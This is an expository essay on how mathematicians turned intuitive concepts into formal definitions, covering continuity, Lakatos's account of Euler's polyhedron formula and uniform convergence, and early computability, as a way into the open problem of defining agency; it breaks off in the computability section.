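# How researchers arrive at formal definitions of agency and other intuitive concepts

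## Intuitive concepts and formal definitions

People used the concepts of continuity, computation, randomness and information long before anyone could define them exactly. A surveyor could tell a continuous boundary from a broken one, and a clerk knew when he had finished a computation. Mathematicians defined these concepts later, most of them between about 1820 and the 1970s, and often after several failed attempts. Agency has no exact definition yet. An agent is a system that people describe as acting towards goals, and agency is the property that makes it one. Researchers have tried to define agency mathematically since 1943 and still disagree about which systems have it.

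An *intuitive concept* is one that people apply by examples and judgement, with fair agreement but without an exact definition. A *formal definition* is a mathematical statement that settles whether, or to what degree, the concept applies to each object of a stated kind. The *extension* of a concept or definition is the set of things it applies to. A *candidate definition* is a formal definition that someone has proposed but others have not yet accepted. A *counterexample* is a case where a candidate definition conflicts with the intuitive concept. (Mathematicians also use the word for a case where a claimed theorem fails.) A *requirement* is a property that any acceptable definition must have, stated before anyone chooses the definition.

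### Concepts without definitions

In Plato's *Theaetetus*, Socrates asks what knowledge is, and the young mathematician Theaetetus answers with a list: geometry, cobblery, carpentry, and the skills of other craftsmen. According to Sereni (2024), *Definitions and Mathematical Knowledge*, Socrates wants to know what the examples have in common, a criterion that would also decide new cases. Still, Theaetetus does have the concept, since he could hardly have produced the list without it.

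Most people hold their mathematical concepts in much the same way. Tall and Vinner (1981), in *Concept Image and Concept Definition in Mathematics*, use the term "concept image" for everything a person associates with a concept, including pictures, remembered properties, and procedures that have worked before. The image develops from the examples the person has met. A child who has subtracted only positive whole numbers may come to believe that subtraction always makes a number smaller, which causes trouble when the child starts working with negative numbers. The image can also be inconsistent. Fourteen of 36 students arriving at an English university said both that 1 + 9/10 + 9/100 + … has the limit 2 and that 0.999… is less than 1. The two questions brought up different parts of the image, so the students didn't notice the conflict.

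Tall and Vinner also asked 41 students with high grades in school mathematics which of five functions were continuous. All 41 said yes to x², and only one said yes to a function that is 0 up to x = 0 and 1 afterwards. This is the level of agreement one expects for an intuitive concept. But for a function that stays at 0 up to x = 0 and then rises as x, 27 students said continuous and 12 said discontinuous. For 1/x, 35 said discontinuous. Their reasons varied more than their answers. Some wanted the graph "all in one piece", others wanted a single formula, and one objection to the function that stays at 0 and then rises was its sudden change of gradient. The reasons differed even for x², which at least one student called continuous because it has a single formula.

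With a formal definition, the answers to such questions no longer depend on who is judging, and proofs have something to start from. Another of Tall and Vinner's tests shows the second benefit. They asked 22 final-year students whether the following is true: if f(x) approaches b as x approaches a, and g(y) approaches c as y approaches b, then g(f(x)) approaches c as x approaches a. Twenty-one said yes and kept that answer when pressed. For a counterexample, let f(x) be 0 everywhere, and let g(y) be 0 except that g(0) = 1. The definition of a limit ignores what happens at the point itself, so g(y) approaches 0 as y approaches 0. But g(f(x)) is g(0), which is 1, for every x. The students had worked with that definition for two years, but they relied instead on a picture of one quantity closing in on another.

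### Stipulating, describing, replacing

People may define words for different purposes, and objections that would defeat one kind of definition do not apply to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) illustrates pure stipulation with the invented word "raimex", defined as a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. Nobody can object that the definition is wrong about raimexes, because the word had no earlier meaning. A philosopher who defines "know" or "free" is usually describing a meaning that the word already has, so a mismatch with usage counts against the definition.

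Another way to define a vague or imperfect concept is to keep its central uses and decide the rest afresh, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called explication. The standard illustration is the ordered pair, two things taken in a definite order. Mathematicians need only that (x, y) = (z, w) exactly when x = z and y = w. This is a requirement in the sense given above, and many constructions meet it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual one, which identifies (x, y) with the set {{x}, {x, y}}. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, in his web essay *Two definitions of 'definition'*, uses {x, {x, y}} and adds that {x, {x, {y}}} would have done as well. These constructions differ on whether x is a member of the pair, but this doesn't matter to people who use ordered pairs, because the question arises only once pairs are defined as sets.

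Gowers says he had no trouble thinking about ordered pairs long before anybody told him the "correct" definition. In his view, the true definition is, in a sense, the requirement that two pairs are equal exactly when their first elements are equal and their second elements are equal. The set used to define a pair serves to show that something satisfies this requirement. This approach works well when people can agree on the requirement beforehand, but they could not work out the requirement for continuity from the word alone.

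### Two concepts under the word "continuous"

The word "continuous" suggests a change without jumps, so that a small step in the input makes only a small difference to the output. It also suggests a change that passes through every value in between, as when a car cannot go from 30 to 50 kilometres an hour without at some moment going 40. Most people would think these two descriptions mean the same thing.

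Bernard Bolzano, in Prague, built his definition on the first idea. In an 1817 pamphlet, he called a function continuous if the difference f(x + ω) − f(x) can be made smaller than any given quantity, provided ω can be taken as small as one pleases. He wanted to prove that a polynomial takes every value between two of its values without relying on geometry, time or motion, as earlier proofs had. If he had defined continuity as passing through every value in between, continuous functions would have had this property by definition, and he would have needed another way to show that polynomials have it. In Paris, Augustin-Louis Cauchy required in his 1821 textbook that an infinitely small increment in the variable always produce an infinitely small increment in the function. Historians often treat the two definitions as essentially the same. Bair, Błaszczyk and colleagues (2020), in *Continuity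 between Cauchy and Bolzano*, disagree because Cauchy used infinitesimals and Bolzano, in 1817, did not.

The modern version, closer to Bolzano's wording, applies to a function f at a point a of its domain D (the set of inputs for which f has a value):

for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, for every x in D, |x − a| < δ implies |f(x) − f(a)| < ε.

In symbols: ∀ε > 0 ∃δ > 0 ∀x ∈ D (|x − a| < δ ⇒ |f(x) − f(a)| < ε).

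The definition of continuity can be read as a game between two players. The first names a positive tolerance ε, however small. The second must answer with a positive distance δ such that every input within δ of a gives an output within ε of f(a). If the second player can always answer, f is continuous at a. A function is continuous if it is continuous at every point of its domain. By this definition 1/x is continuous, since 0 lies outside its domain. The 35 students who said it was not continuous were using a different concept of continuity.

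The idea of passing through every value in between has an exact form too. A function has the *intermediate value property* if, for any two inputs a < b and any value v between f(a) and f(b), some input c between a and b gives f(c) = v. Every continuous function on an unbroken interval of real numbers has this property; that is the intermediate value theorem. The converse fails. Take

f(x) = sin(1/x) for x ≠ 0, and f(0) = 0.

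As x shrinks towards 0, 1/x grows without bound, so sin(1/x) oscillates between −1 and 1 infinitely many times.

This function is not continuous at 0. Suppose the challenger names ε = 1/2. Whatever δ the other player answers with, some whole number n is large enough to make x = 1/(2πn + π/2) smaller than δ. At that x, the function equals sin(2πn + π/2) = 1, but f(0) = 0. The outputs differ by 1, which is more than ε, so no δ works.

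It nevertheless has the intermediate value property. Let a < b, and let v be any value between f(a) and f(b). If the interval from a to b does not include 0, f is continuous on it, so by the intermediate value theorem f equals v somewhere in the interval. If the interval does include 0, then b > 0 or a < 0. Suppose b > 0, and choose n large enough that 1/(2πn) < b. As x moves from 1/(2π(n + 1)) to 1/(2πn), 1/x covers one full cycle of the sine, so f takes every value from −1 to 1, including v, between 0 and b. If a < 0, the same argument works to the left of 0.

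So the function takes every value in between, yet its outputs do not approach a single value as the input nears 0. The phrase "no jumps" is also imprecise. If a jump means that a function approaches one value on one side of a point and a different value on the other, f has no jump at 0, because it does not approach a single value on either side.

Conversely, a function can be continuous and still jump from one value to another if its domain has holes. Tall and Vinner describe a function defined only on the rational numbers (the fractions) that is 0 below √2 and 1 above it. Since √2 is not a fraction, the jump falls between points of the domain. The function is therefore continuous at every point where it is defined, although it never takes a value between 0 and 1.

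Mathematicians could have used the word "continuous" for functions that take all intermediate values, but the sum of two such functions may not have that property. Let g(x) = −sin(1/x) for x ≠ 0, and g(0) = 1. g takes all intermediate values, by the same argument as for f. But f + g is 0 everywhere except at x = 0, where it is 1, so it takes no value between 0 and 1. The sum of two continuous functions is always continuous, and much of calculus depends on being able to combine functions in ways like this without checking the result each time.

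Bolzano saw the difference in the 1830s. He attributed the intermediate-value definition to the textbook writer Abraham Kästner and the philosopher Jakob Fries, and called it "too wide". Bair and colleagues think he misread Kästner, at least in part. In his 1766 book on mechanics, Kästner describes a body that bounces back, so that its speed shrinks to zero and then grows in the opposite direction. A sentence or two later, in the same paragraph, he states the general law that every change goes through infinitely small gradations. Bair and colleagues take the general law as Kästner's definition and the bouncing body as an application of it, which seems the natural reading. On either reading, nothing in the passage suggests that Kästner thought the two ideas could conflict.

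### How candidate definitions fail

The intermediate value property is too wide as a definition of continuity, because sin(1/x) has it but isn't continuous in the sense calculus needs. "Given by a single formula", which Leonhard Euler and other eighteenth-century analysts had in mind when they called a curve continuous, is too narrow. It rules out the flat-then-rising function, whose graph has no break. Researchers usually repair a definition in the way Sereni describes: they state conditions, check which cases these wrongly leave out or let in, adjust the conditions and check again.

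That procedure depends on the cases people think of checking. In the 1870s the French mathematician Jules Houël sent drafts of a calculus textbook to his colleague Gaston Darboux, who answered with awkward functions. One of them, according to Barnett's *Monsters in the Mathematics Classroom*, was x² sin(1/x), with the value 0 at x = 0. It has a derivative everywhere, equal to 0 at x = 0 and 2x sin(1/x) − cos(1/x) elsewhere, but near 0 the derivative swings between roughly −1 and 1, so it is not continuous there. Bolzano had published a supposed proof in 1816 that derivatives are always continuous. Barnett summarizes Houël's reply as saying that they are continuous for all the functions he considers. He was probably right about those functions, but familiar functions would never have exposed the hidden assumptions that Darboux was looking for in Houël's proofs, such as uniform convergence.

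Philosophers draw a related distinction between a definition with no actual counterexamples and one with no possible counterexamples. "The first President of the United States" has no actual counterexamples as a definition of George Washington, but someone else could have won the office. The distinction is hard to see in mathematics, because a possible function is one that somebody can write down. It matters a good deal for agency, because a definition that correctly classifies every existing animal and machine may still misclassify something engineers build later.

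A definition can also cover exactly the right cases and still be of little use. In set theory, the number 4 is defined as a certain set built up from the empty set. Gowers warns against supposing that such constructions reveal the essence of what they define, since they are useful mainly as secure foundations. He advises looking at the properties a textbook proves right after the definition, because those are what mathematicians go on to use. Defining an agent as "whatever competent judges would call an agent" would have a similar weakness. It might get every agreed case right, but an engineer would learn nothing from it about an unfamiliar machine.

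### Six test cases for agency

A convenient way to test any definition of agency is to apply it to six systems: a rock, a thermostat, a bacterium, a chess program, a company and a person. Few people would dispute that the person is an agent and the rock is not. A person who finds the road to the station closed looks for another road, while a rock that rolls down a slope into a wall stays there.

A thermostat turns the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough, whatever caused the temperature to change. That looks like acting towards a goal, but somebody else chose the temperature, and the mechanism may be just a strip of metal that bends. Many bacteria swim towards food by changing direction less often while its concentration rises. No engineer gave them that aim, which is a reason to call them agents, but a fairly short chain of chemical reactions explains the behaviour,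 and some people see no need to mention goals at all. A chess program compares a vast number of continuations before it moves and beats nearly every human player, though its programmers fixed its aim, and that aim is limited to chess. A company can pursue a strategy for decades while its entire staff changes. Yet people carry out or set up everything it does, so one might count only the people as agents.

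A person corrects course after a disturbance, has goals of their own, weighs alternatives before acting, and is a single thing with a clear boundary. Each of the four middle cases clearly has only some of these features. Everyday talk rarely forces us to choose which of them make something an agent, just as nobody had to choose between the two ideas of continuity as long as the functions were curves they could draw. Two people who disagree about the thermostat may therefore disagree about what thermostats do, or they may be using the same word for different concepts, as the students seem to have done with 1/x.

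## Polyhedra and uniform convergence, 1750 to 1900: definitions that came out of proofs

Euclid defined the cube, the pyramid and the prism, but he used the general word "polyhedron" without defining it. This caused little trouble for about two thousand years. In the early nineteenth century, mathematicians had a theorem about all polyhedra, a proof of it, and several solids for which it was false, so they had to decide whether those solids were polyhedra.

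The philosopher Imre Lakatos gave the best-known account of the polyhedra case in *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (1963), which presents it as a classroom conversation, with the real history in the footnotes. He thought exact definitions often come out of attempts to repair a proof, and he later supported this with a second case, about sums of continuous functions.

### Euler's formula and Cauchy's proof

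In 1750 Leonhard Euler was looking for a way to classify solids with flat faces. Polygons are easy to classify by their number of sides, but the number of faces does not do the same for solids. A cube has six faces, and so does a pyramid on a five-sided base. Euler therefore also counted the corners, or vertices, and the lines where two faces meet, for which he brought in a new term, "edge". With V vertices, E edges and F faces, he found that

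V − E + F = 2

for every solid he checked. The cube gives 8 − 12 + 6, and the pyramid 6 − 10 + 6.

René Descartes had come close to Euler's formula around 1639. He knew that the faces of a solid have 2F + 2V − 4 angles in all, and that this is twice the number of edges. Together these facts give the formula, but he did not combine them. Lakatos thinks this was because Descartes still reasoned about angles and faces and had no separate concept of an edge.

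Euler at first admitted that he had no strict proof. Cauchy's proof, which Lakatos dates to 1811 and which appeared in print in 1813, was the one that convinced most people. In Lakatos's retelling, the solid is hollow and made of thin rubber, so if one face is cut out, the rest can be stretched flat. The edges may bend, but the numbers of vertices and edges stay the same and only one face is lost, so it is enough to show that V − E + F = 1 for the flat network. For a cube, the network is a small square inside a large one, with lines joining their corners, which gives 8 − 12 + 5 = 1.

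The next step is to draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and splits one face into two, so V − E + F does not change. The cube's five remaining faces need one diagonal each, which gives 8 − 17 + 10 = 1.

The last step is to remove the triangles one at a time. If a triangle has one side on the outer boundary of the network, removing it takes away one edge and one face. If it has two sides there, removing it takes away two edges, one face and the vertex between those edges. V − E + F stays the same in both cases. The last triangle has 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, so the whole network also had 1. Adding back the face removed at the start of the proof gives 2 for the solid.

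As late as 1890 the French mathematician Ernest de Jonquières wrote that all indecision should have disappeared in 1811.

### Solids for which the formula fails

Simon Lhuilier published two counterexamples in 1812–13, within about a year of the proof: a cube with a cubic cavity inside it and a solid shaped like a picture frame. He had seen real examples of the first kind in a friend's mineral collection, which had transparent crystals with an opaque crystal inside. The table adds two more solids that Lakatos discusses.

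| Solid | V | E | F | V − E + F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Cube with a cubic cavity | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 |
| Picture frame | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 |
| Cube with a smaller cube on one face | 16 | 24 | 11 | 3 |
| Small stellated dodecahedron | 12 | 30 | 12 | −6 |

Cauchy assumed in his first step that the surface was in one piece. When the cube has a cavity, we can cut a face out of the outer cube and flatten the rest, but the inner cube remains as a separate closed surface.

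The picture frame consists of four beams that meet at slanted joints, so it has sixteen four-sided faces. Its surface is in one piece, but the first step fails here too. After we remove a face, we still cannot spread the rest out flat without tearing it, because of the opening in the middle.

*An Examination of Counterexamples in Proofs and Refutations* (Bağçe and Başkent, 2009) explains why a cube with a smaller cube on top passes the first step of Cauchy's proof but fails at the second. The small cube sits in the middle of a face, so the visible part of that face is a square ring. Drawing a line from an outer corner of the ring to an inner one adds an edge but leaves the ring in one piece, just as cutting once across a rubber band does. Cauchy had assumed that every diagonal splits a face in two.

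The small stellated dodecahedron is a spiky solid that Johannes Kepler described in 1619 and called the urchin. Its faces are twelve five-pointed stars. Each star has five long edges that cross one another, and two stars share each edge, so the solid has 30 edges. Louis Poinsot pointed out in 1809, before Cauchy's proof, that Euler's formula fails for it.

The flattening fails again for the urchin. If we treat each of its stars as a flexible five-sided sheet and glue the twelve sheets together along the edges the stars share, we get a closed surface like a doughnut with four holes. The crossing edges don't explain the failure, because the great stellated dodecahedron also has twelve star-shaped faces, and its count is 20 − 30 + 12 = 2. We can also count the 60 small triangles visible on the outside of the urchin as its faces, which gives 32 − 90 + 60 = 2. So whether the urchin is a counterexample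 depends on what counts as a face.

### What mathematicians did about the counterexamples

Jonquières argued that the cube with a cavity is really two polyhedra, because a point moving along the outer surface can never reach the inner one. He also excluded the picture frame, because any plane through a point in its opening has a cross-section with the frame made up of two separate polygons. Lakatos calls this *monster-barring*, which means changing a definition to exclude a counterexample.

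Several early definitions of "polyhedron" fit into a sequence of this kind. In 1794, Adrien-Marie Legendre defined it as any solid with flat faces, which included the cube with a cavity. Defining a polyhedron as a surface made of polygons excludes that cube, because the cavity gives it two separate surfaces. But this definition still includes two tetrahedra (pyramids with four triangular faces) that share an edge, for which vertices minus edges plus faces is 6 − 11 + 8 = 3. August Möbius excluded that pair in 1865 by requiring exactly two polygons to meet at every edge. He also required that any polygon be reachable from any other without passing through a vertex, which excludes two tetrahedra that touch at a corner. Lakatos complains that modern textbooks repeat the definition without explaining its purpose.

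Each of these definitions deals with the counterexamples its author knew about, but it can still be too wide or too narrow. Lakatos notes that Jonquières's test with planes also excludes some dented solids that have no hole and to which Cauchy's proof applies. Ludwig Schläfli had rejected the urchin in 1852 because it did not satisfy Euler's formula. One of Lakatos's pupils mockingly suggests defining a polyhedron as any system of polygons for which V − E + F = 2. That would make the theorem true by definition, but one would have to count a solid's vertices, edges and faces to find out whether the theorem applied to it.

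A more honest response, which Lakatos calls *exception-barring*, is to admit that the counterexamples are polyhedra and restrict the theorem. One way is to list the features to exclude, such as cavities and tunnels, but the cube with a smaller cube on top has neither and still breaks the formula. Another is to restrict the theorem to solids that seem safe, such as convex ones, which have no dents. The theorem is true of these, but it is also true of an L-shaped block, which is not convex (12 − 18 + 8 = 2), and the restriction does not help explain why.

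Lakatos's own recommendation is to go back to the proof, find the step that fails for the counterexample, and add that step to the theorem as a condition. He calls this *lemma-incorporation*, a lemma being an auxiliary claim within a proof. For Cauchy's proof the improved theorem says that V − E + F = 2 for every polyhedron that meets two conditions:

- after we remove one face, we can stretch the rest flat without tearing it;
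- every face is in one piece and has no hole in it.

Lakatos calls a polyhedron that meets the first condition "simple". This is a *proof-generated definition*, meaning that its conditions are the ones a proof turned out to need. Someone who had only looked at cubes and pyramids would hardly have chosen "can be flattened after a face is removed" as the defining property.

Looking for such conditions can also reveal errors in a proof that leave the theorem true. Removing a triangle from the middle of the flattened cube removes a face but no edge or vertex. That contradicts Cauchy's third step as Lakatos's teacher first states it, though the cube satisfies Euler's formula. Removing only boundary triangles avoids this problem, but a badly chosen boundary triangle can be the last link between two parts of the network, and removing it then takes away two edges and a face but no vertex. So the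 proof also needs a suitable order of removal. Such an order always exists for a flat network without gaps, but this must be proved separately.

Conditions found in this way may be stronger than necessary. Suppose the front and back of the picture frame are each a single ring-shaped face. The count becomes 16 − 24 + 10 = 2. The frame now fails both conditions above but still satisfies the formula, because the effects of the opening and the two rings cancel out.

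### From solids to lists

Gregory Currie sees a further choice here. Currie (1979), in *Lakatos's Philosophy of Mathematics*, asks whether the aim is to find the polyhedra for which the number is 2, or a relation between V, E and F that covers the others too. Mathematicians found such a relation. If the surface is in one piece and no face has a hole in it,

V − E + F = 2 − 2g,

where g is the number of holes through the surface. The ordinary cube has g = 0, the picture frame g = 1 and the urchin, with stars as faces, g = 4. On this view the picture frame is no longer an exception, just the simplest case with a hole. Currie warns that one could go on widening a concept indefinitely, until someone has to decide how many faces a continuous function has. He doubts that any general rule says where to stop. The best he can offer is that a worthwhile extension leads to interesting new conjectures,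 and he admits that this is hardly satisfactory.

By the 1890s, when Henri Poincaré proved the theorem again, mathematicians could define a polyhedron without giving it a shape in space, as a list of vertices, edges and faces with a record of which vertices belong to which edges and which edges belong to which faces. Poincaré's proof works mainly by counting loops. *Proofs and Refutations* (Lakatos, 1976) presents it using vector algebra.

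Take a network of edges in one piece. To connect V vertices without forming any loop takes V − 1 edges, and each further edge creates one new loop. The network therefore has E − V + 1 independent loops, from which one can build all the others by combining them and cancelling any edge that occurs twice. The boundary of each face is also a loop. If we combine the boundaries of all the faces, every edge cancels, because it belongs to exactly two faces. So one boundary follows from the rest, and F − 1 of them are independent. If the boundaries of faces are enough to build every loop, the two numbers must be equal:

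E − V + 1 = F − 1, and therefore V − E + F = 2.

The picture frame has 32 − 16 + 1 = 17 independent loops but only 15 independent face boundaries. One of the two missing loops runs round the frame, and the other runs round a single beam. The urchin has 19 independent loops and 11 independent face boundaries.

This proof requires every loop to be a combination of face boundaries. That requirement replaces Cauchy's condition about flattening, and it doesn't depend on imagining the surface as rubber. Lakatos's pupils question whether translating "polyhedron" into vector algebra changes its meaning, and Currie says the book never really settles this. The same doubt applies to any formal definition, since a proof about the defined objects cannot show that they are the ones people had in mind.

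### Cauchy's theorem about sums

Lakatos's editors knew that some mathematicians thought his method suited only polyhedra, where one can see the counterexamples. The book therefore includes a second case, from the theory of continuous functions.

In the 1821 textbook that contains his definition of continuity, Cauchy claimed that if every term of a convergent series is a continuous function, then the sum is continuous too. A series converges at x if the sums of its first n terms approach a fixed value as n grows. Write s(x) for that value, sₙ(x) for the sum of the first n terms, and rₙ(x) for the remainder, so that s(x) = sₙ(x) + rₙ(x). Cauchy's reasoning, in modern notation, compares the sum at a point a with the sum at a nearby point x:

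|s(x) − s(a)| ≤ |sₙ(x) − sₙ(a)| + |rₙ(x)| + |rₙ(a)|.

The first part on the right is small when x is close to a, because a sum of finitely many continuous functions is continuous. The two remainders are small when n is large, because the series converges. So s(x) is close to s(a).

In 1826 the Norwegian mathematician Niels Henrik Abel observed that the theorem "suffers exceptions", as *A two-track tour of Cauchy's Cours* (2021) recounts. His example was

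sin φ − ½ sin 2φ + ⅓ sin 3φ − …

Every term is continuous. For φ between −π and π the sum is φ/2, so it approaches π/2 as φ approaches π from below. At φ = π every term is 0, so the sum is 0. Just beyond π the sum is close to −π/2.

According to Lakatos, Abel responded by exception-barring. He wanted to state such theorems only for power series, which are sums of the form a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + …. Currie objects that this leaves out many functions for which the theorem holds, such as the sum sin φ + ¼ sin 2φ + ⅑ sin 3φ + …, which is continuous but isn't a power series.

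### The order of two quantifiers

In 1847, Philipp Ludwig von Seidel went back to Cauchy's proof and found its hidden assumption, that the same n in the inequality above makes the remainder small at a and at every nearby x. Convergence at each point guarantees only that some n works for each x, and the n required may grow without limit as x approaches a. George Gabriel Stokes published related work in the same year.

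The functions x, x², x³, … show the difference. When 0 ≤ x < 1, xⁿ approaches 0 as n grows. It first falls below 0.1 at n = 22 for x = 0.9, at n = 230 for x = 0.99, and at n = 2,302 for x = 0.999. No single n brings xⁿ below 0.1 for every x in this range. With n = 2,302, for example, xⁿ is still about 0.79 at x = 0.9999.

A sequence of functions fₙ converges to f *pointwise* if

∀ε > 0 ∀x ∃N ∀n ≥ N: |fₙ(x) − f(x)| < ε.

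It converges *uniformly* if

∀ε > 0 ∃N ∀x ∀n ≥ N: |fₙ(x) − f(x)| < ε.

The only change is that "there is an N" now comes before "for every x". In the earlier game with ε and δ, this means the second player hears both ε and x before choosing N in the pointwise case, but only ε in the uniform case. On [0, 1), xⁿ converges pointwise to 0 but not uniformly. On [0, 0.9] it converges uniformly, because an N that works for x = 0.9 also works for every smaller x in the interval.

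A series converges uniformly if its partial sums sₙ do, and Cauchy's proof then works. Let s be the sum of the series. Given ε > 0, we can choose n so that the remainder |s(x) − sₙ(x)| is less than ε/3 for every x. Since sₙ is continuous at a, there is a δ > 0 such that |sₙ(x) − sₙ(a)| is less than ε/3 for every x within δ of a. For these x, |s(x) − s(a)| is at most the sum of this difference and the remainders at x and a, so it is less than ε.

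The powers of x on the interval from 0 to 1, including x = 1, give a simpler counterexample than Abel's. The series x + (x² − x) + (x³ − x²) + … has partial sums x, x², x³ and so on, which are all continuous. Its sum is 0 for 0 ≤ x < 1 and 1 at x = 1, so it is discontinuous at x = 1.

As with polyhedra, the condition used in the proof is sufficient but not necessary. Uniform convergence guarantees that a limit of continuous functions is continuous, but the limit can be continuous without it. On [0, 1), for example, xⁿ converges to 0, which is continuous, but the convergence isn't uniform. Defining uniform convergence as "whatever makes the limit continuous" would therefore have produced a weaker condition.

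The definition of uniform convergence has lasted partly because other proofs need it. *Another case-study in the method of proofs and refutations* (2015), the appendix that deals with Cauchy's theorem, describes this as a common later stage, in which mathematicians find the new concept in the proofs of other theorems. Theorems about integration are one example. The functions n·xⁿ⁻¹ also approach 0 at every x in [0, 1), but the area under each of their graphs from 0 to 1 is 1, while the area under the limit is 0. When continuous functions converge uniformly on such an interval, the areas under their graphs do approach the area under the limit.

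### Objections to Lakatos's history

Historians still argue about whether Cauchy made the 1821 mistake described above. In 1853 he restated the theorem, requiring the series to converge "always". He then considered a series much like Abel's, sin x + ½ sin 2x + ⅓ sin 3x + …, whose sum jumps at x = 0. *Who Gave you the Cauchy-Weierstrass Tale?* (2011) describes how he examined its remainder at x = 1/n. As n grows, the remainder after n terms at that point approaches about 0.62 instead of 0, so by Cauchy's standard the series does not "always" converge and the theorem does not apply to it.

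Many historians take "always" to mean uniform convergence. The rival reading uses Cauchy's infinitesimals and lets x be infinitely close to 0. The series must then also converge at x = 1/n for infinitely large n, and it fails to do so. According to *Historical infinitesimalists and modern historiography of infinitesimals* (2022), Abraham Robinson, who gave infinitesimals a rigorous basis in the 1960s, thought that Cauchy had required convergence only at ordinary numbers in 1821 and at all points in 1853. That would make the 1821 theorem false and the 1853 theorem true. Others say that in 1853 Cauchy only clarified what he had meant all along.

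*Cauchy's infinitesimals, his sum theorem, and foundational paradigms* (2017) favours the infinitesimal reading because Cauchy's text mentions infinitesimals and contains no alternating quantifiers. This is good evidence that he did not have the modern definition, but weaker evidence about what he meant in 1821, when he did not discuss the difficult points.

Currie reports that Lakatos changed his mind in a later essay, where he held that within the older theory of the continuum that Cauchy was using, Cauchy's theorem was true and his proof was as good as an informal proof can be. On this view, Seidel reinterpreted the proof within a different theory and had no error to correct. If so, the first part of Lakatos's original story is wrong. But Seidel still reached his condition by asking what the proof needed once x ranged only over ordinary numbers, so uniform convergence would remain a proof-generated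 definition.

Karl Weierstrass's role complicates this history. He usually gets credit for the modern concept of uniform convergence, often because of a paper dated 1841. Viertel (2020), in *The development of the concept of uniform convergence in Karl Weierstrass's lectures*, doubts the date, because the paper first appeared in 1894 and uses notation and terms that appear in students' notes of his lectures only decades after 1841. The earliest secure evidence is a set of notes from 1861, in which Weierstrass requires the same n for all values of x. As far as Viertel knows, Weierstrass never referred to Cauchy's theorem or to the work of Seidel and Stokes.

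So Weierstrass may well have reached uniform convergence without Abel's counterexample or Seidel's diagnosis. But he introduced it while asking when one can differentiate an infinite series term by term, and to answer that he first needed to know when its sum is continuous. This supports the idea that definitions come from what proofs require, though not the particular sequence of conjecture, proof, counterexample and repair that Lakatos describes.

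It is also unclear how much two cases can show. Lakatos claimed that mathematicians discovered the method only in the 1840s, with Seidel. Corfield (2009), in *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist*, finds this odd because it leaves all earlier mathematics unexplained. He adds that the method poorly describes much recent work, such as discussions of how to generalise the concept of a smooth space. In *Argumentation and the mathematical process*, he argues that the method covers only changes to the definition of a concept and omits more fundamental ways in which theories develop. The philosopher Charlotte Werndl has since described definitions that mathematicians justified in other ways.

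Lakatos's defenders can point to further examples. One is Constantin Carathéodory's definition of a measurable set, a set whose size one can consistently measure. A set A is measurable if, for every set X, the sizes of the parts of X inside and outside A add up to the size of X. (Size here means outer measure, which every set has.) Students often find this condition arbitrary until they see it used in the proof that the sizes of non-overlapping measurable sets add up. But Currie notes that Lakatos gives a historical account of only one of the additional examples in the book, functions of bounded variation, which he traces to Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet's work on which functions one can write as sums of sines and cosines.

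Lakatos also said that his dialogue was a "rationally reconstructed" history and that the real history could differ from it. That answers complaints about dates, but it weakens the history as evidence for a general pattern. Currie thinks Lakatos should have relied less on history and more on the merits of the rules. On that reading, the rules are advice to find the step that fails before changing the definition when a proof and a counterexample conflict. The advice can be good even if few mathematicians before 1847 followed it.

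This method is useful only to people who already have a conjecture and at least a rough proof. Mathematicians were interested in Euler's formula before anyone could say exactly what a polyhedron was, and they were interested in the claim that infinite sums of continuous functions are continuous before anyone had defined uniform convergence. To define agency this way, researchers would need a similarly interesting claim about all agents and an argument for it that they could examine step by step.

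## Computability, 1928 to 1936: definitions that agreed

In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a mechanical procedure that would decide whether any given formula of first-order logic is provable. First-order logic is the logic of "and", "not", "every" and "some", and mathematicians can state most of their theories in it. Hilbert and Ackermann called finding such a procedure the main problem of mathematical logic, and they expected that one existed.

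If someone had found the procedure, other mathematicians would have recognised it as mechanical without a definition. For example, one can test a formula built only from "and", "or" and "not" by trying every combination of true and false. But proving that no procedure exists requires an exact definition of a mechanical procedure, because the proof must rule out procedures that nobody has thought of yet.

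The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) describes the intuitive concept, which logicians call an effective method. An effective method consists of finitely many exact instructions and produces its result in finitely many steps. A person could carry it out with pencil and paper, without insight or ingenuity. This description isn't a formal definition, because it leaves "insight" and "ingenuity" unexplained. But the concept was familiar, since thousands of people worked as "computers", calculating by fixed rules.

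### Primitive recursion

An early candidate definition came from the way people define the operations of arithmetic. To define multiplication by a, it is enough to say that a × 0 = 0 and that a × (n + 1) = (a × n) + a. In general, *primitive recursion* defines a function f from two functions g and h that one already has:

f(0, y) = g(y)

f(n + 1, y) = h(n, f(n, y), y).

The *primitive recursive functions* are those built by repeating this step and substituting functions into one another, starting from the constant 0, the function that adds 1, and the functions that pick out one of their inputs. Anyone can compute them, since finding f(5, y) only takes working through f(0, y), f(1, y) and so on up to f(5, y). Powers, factorials and the nth prime number are primitive recursive.

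The Norwegian logician Thoralf Skolem introduced these functions in 1923. In 1928 Ackermann described a function that a person can plainly compute but that is not primitive recursive. A later and simpler version of it has three rules:

A(0, n) = n + 1

A(m + 1, 0) = A(m, 1)

A(m + 1, n + 1) = A(m, A(m + 1, n)).

For example, A(1, 1) = A(0, A(1, 0)) = A(0, A(0, 1)) = A(0, 2) = 3. The calculation always ends, because each use of a rule either lowers the first input or keeps it the same and lowers the second.

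The values grow very fast. A(1, n) is n + 2, A(2, n) is 2n + 3, and A(3, n) is 2ⁿ⁺³ − 3, but A(4, 2) already has 19,729 digits. For any fixed m, the function is primitive recursive. For every primitive recursive function f of one input, there is also an m such that f(n) < A(m, n) for every n. If A(n, n) were primitive recursive, some m would therefore give A(n, n) < A(m, n) for every n. Setting n = m would make A(m, m) less than itself, which is impossible, so A(n, n) is not primitive recursive.

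### Why allowing undefined values helps

A more general argument also counts against a definition that adds Ackermann's kind of recursion to the permitted steps.

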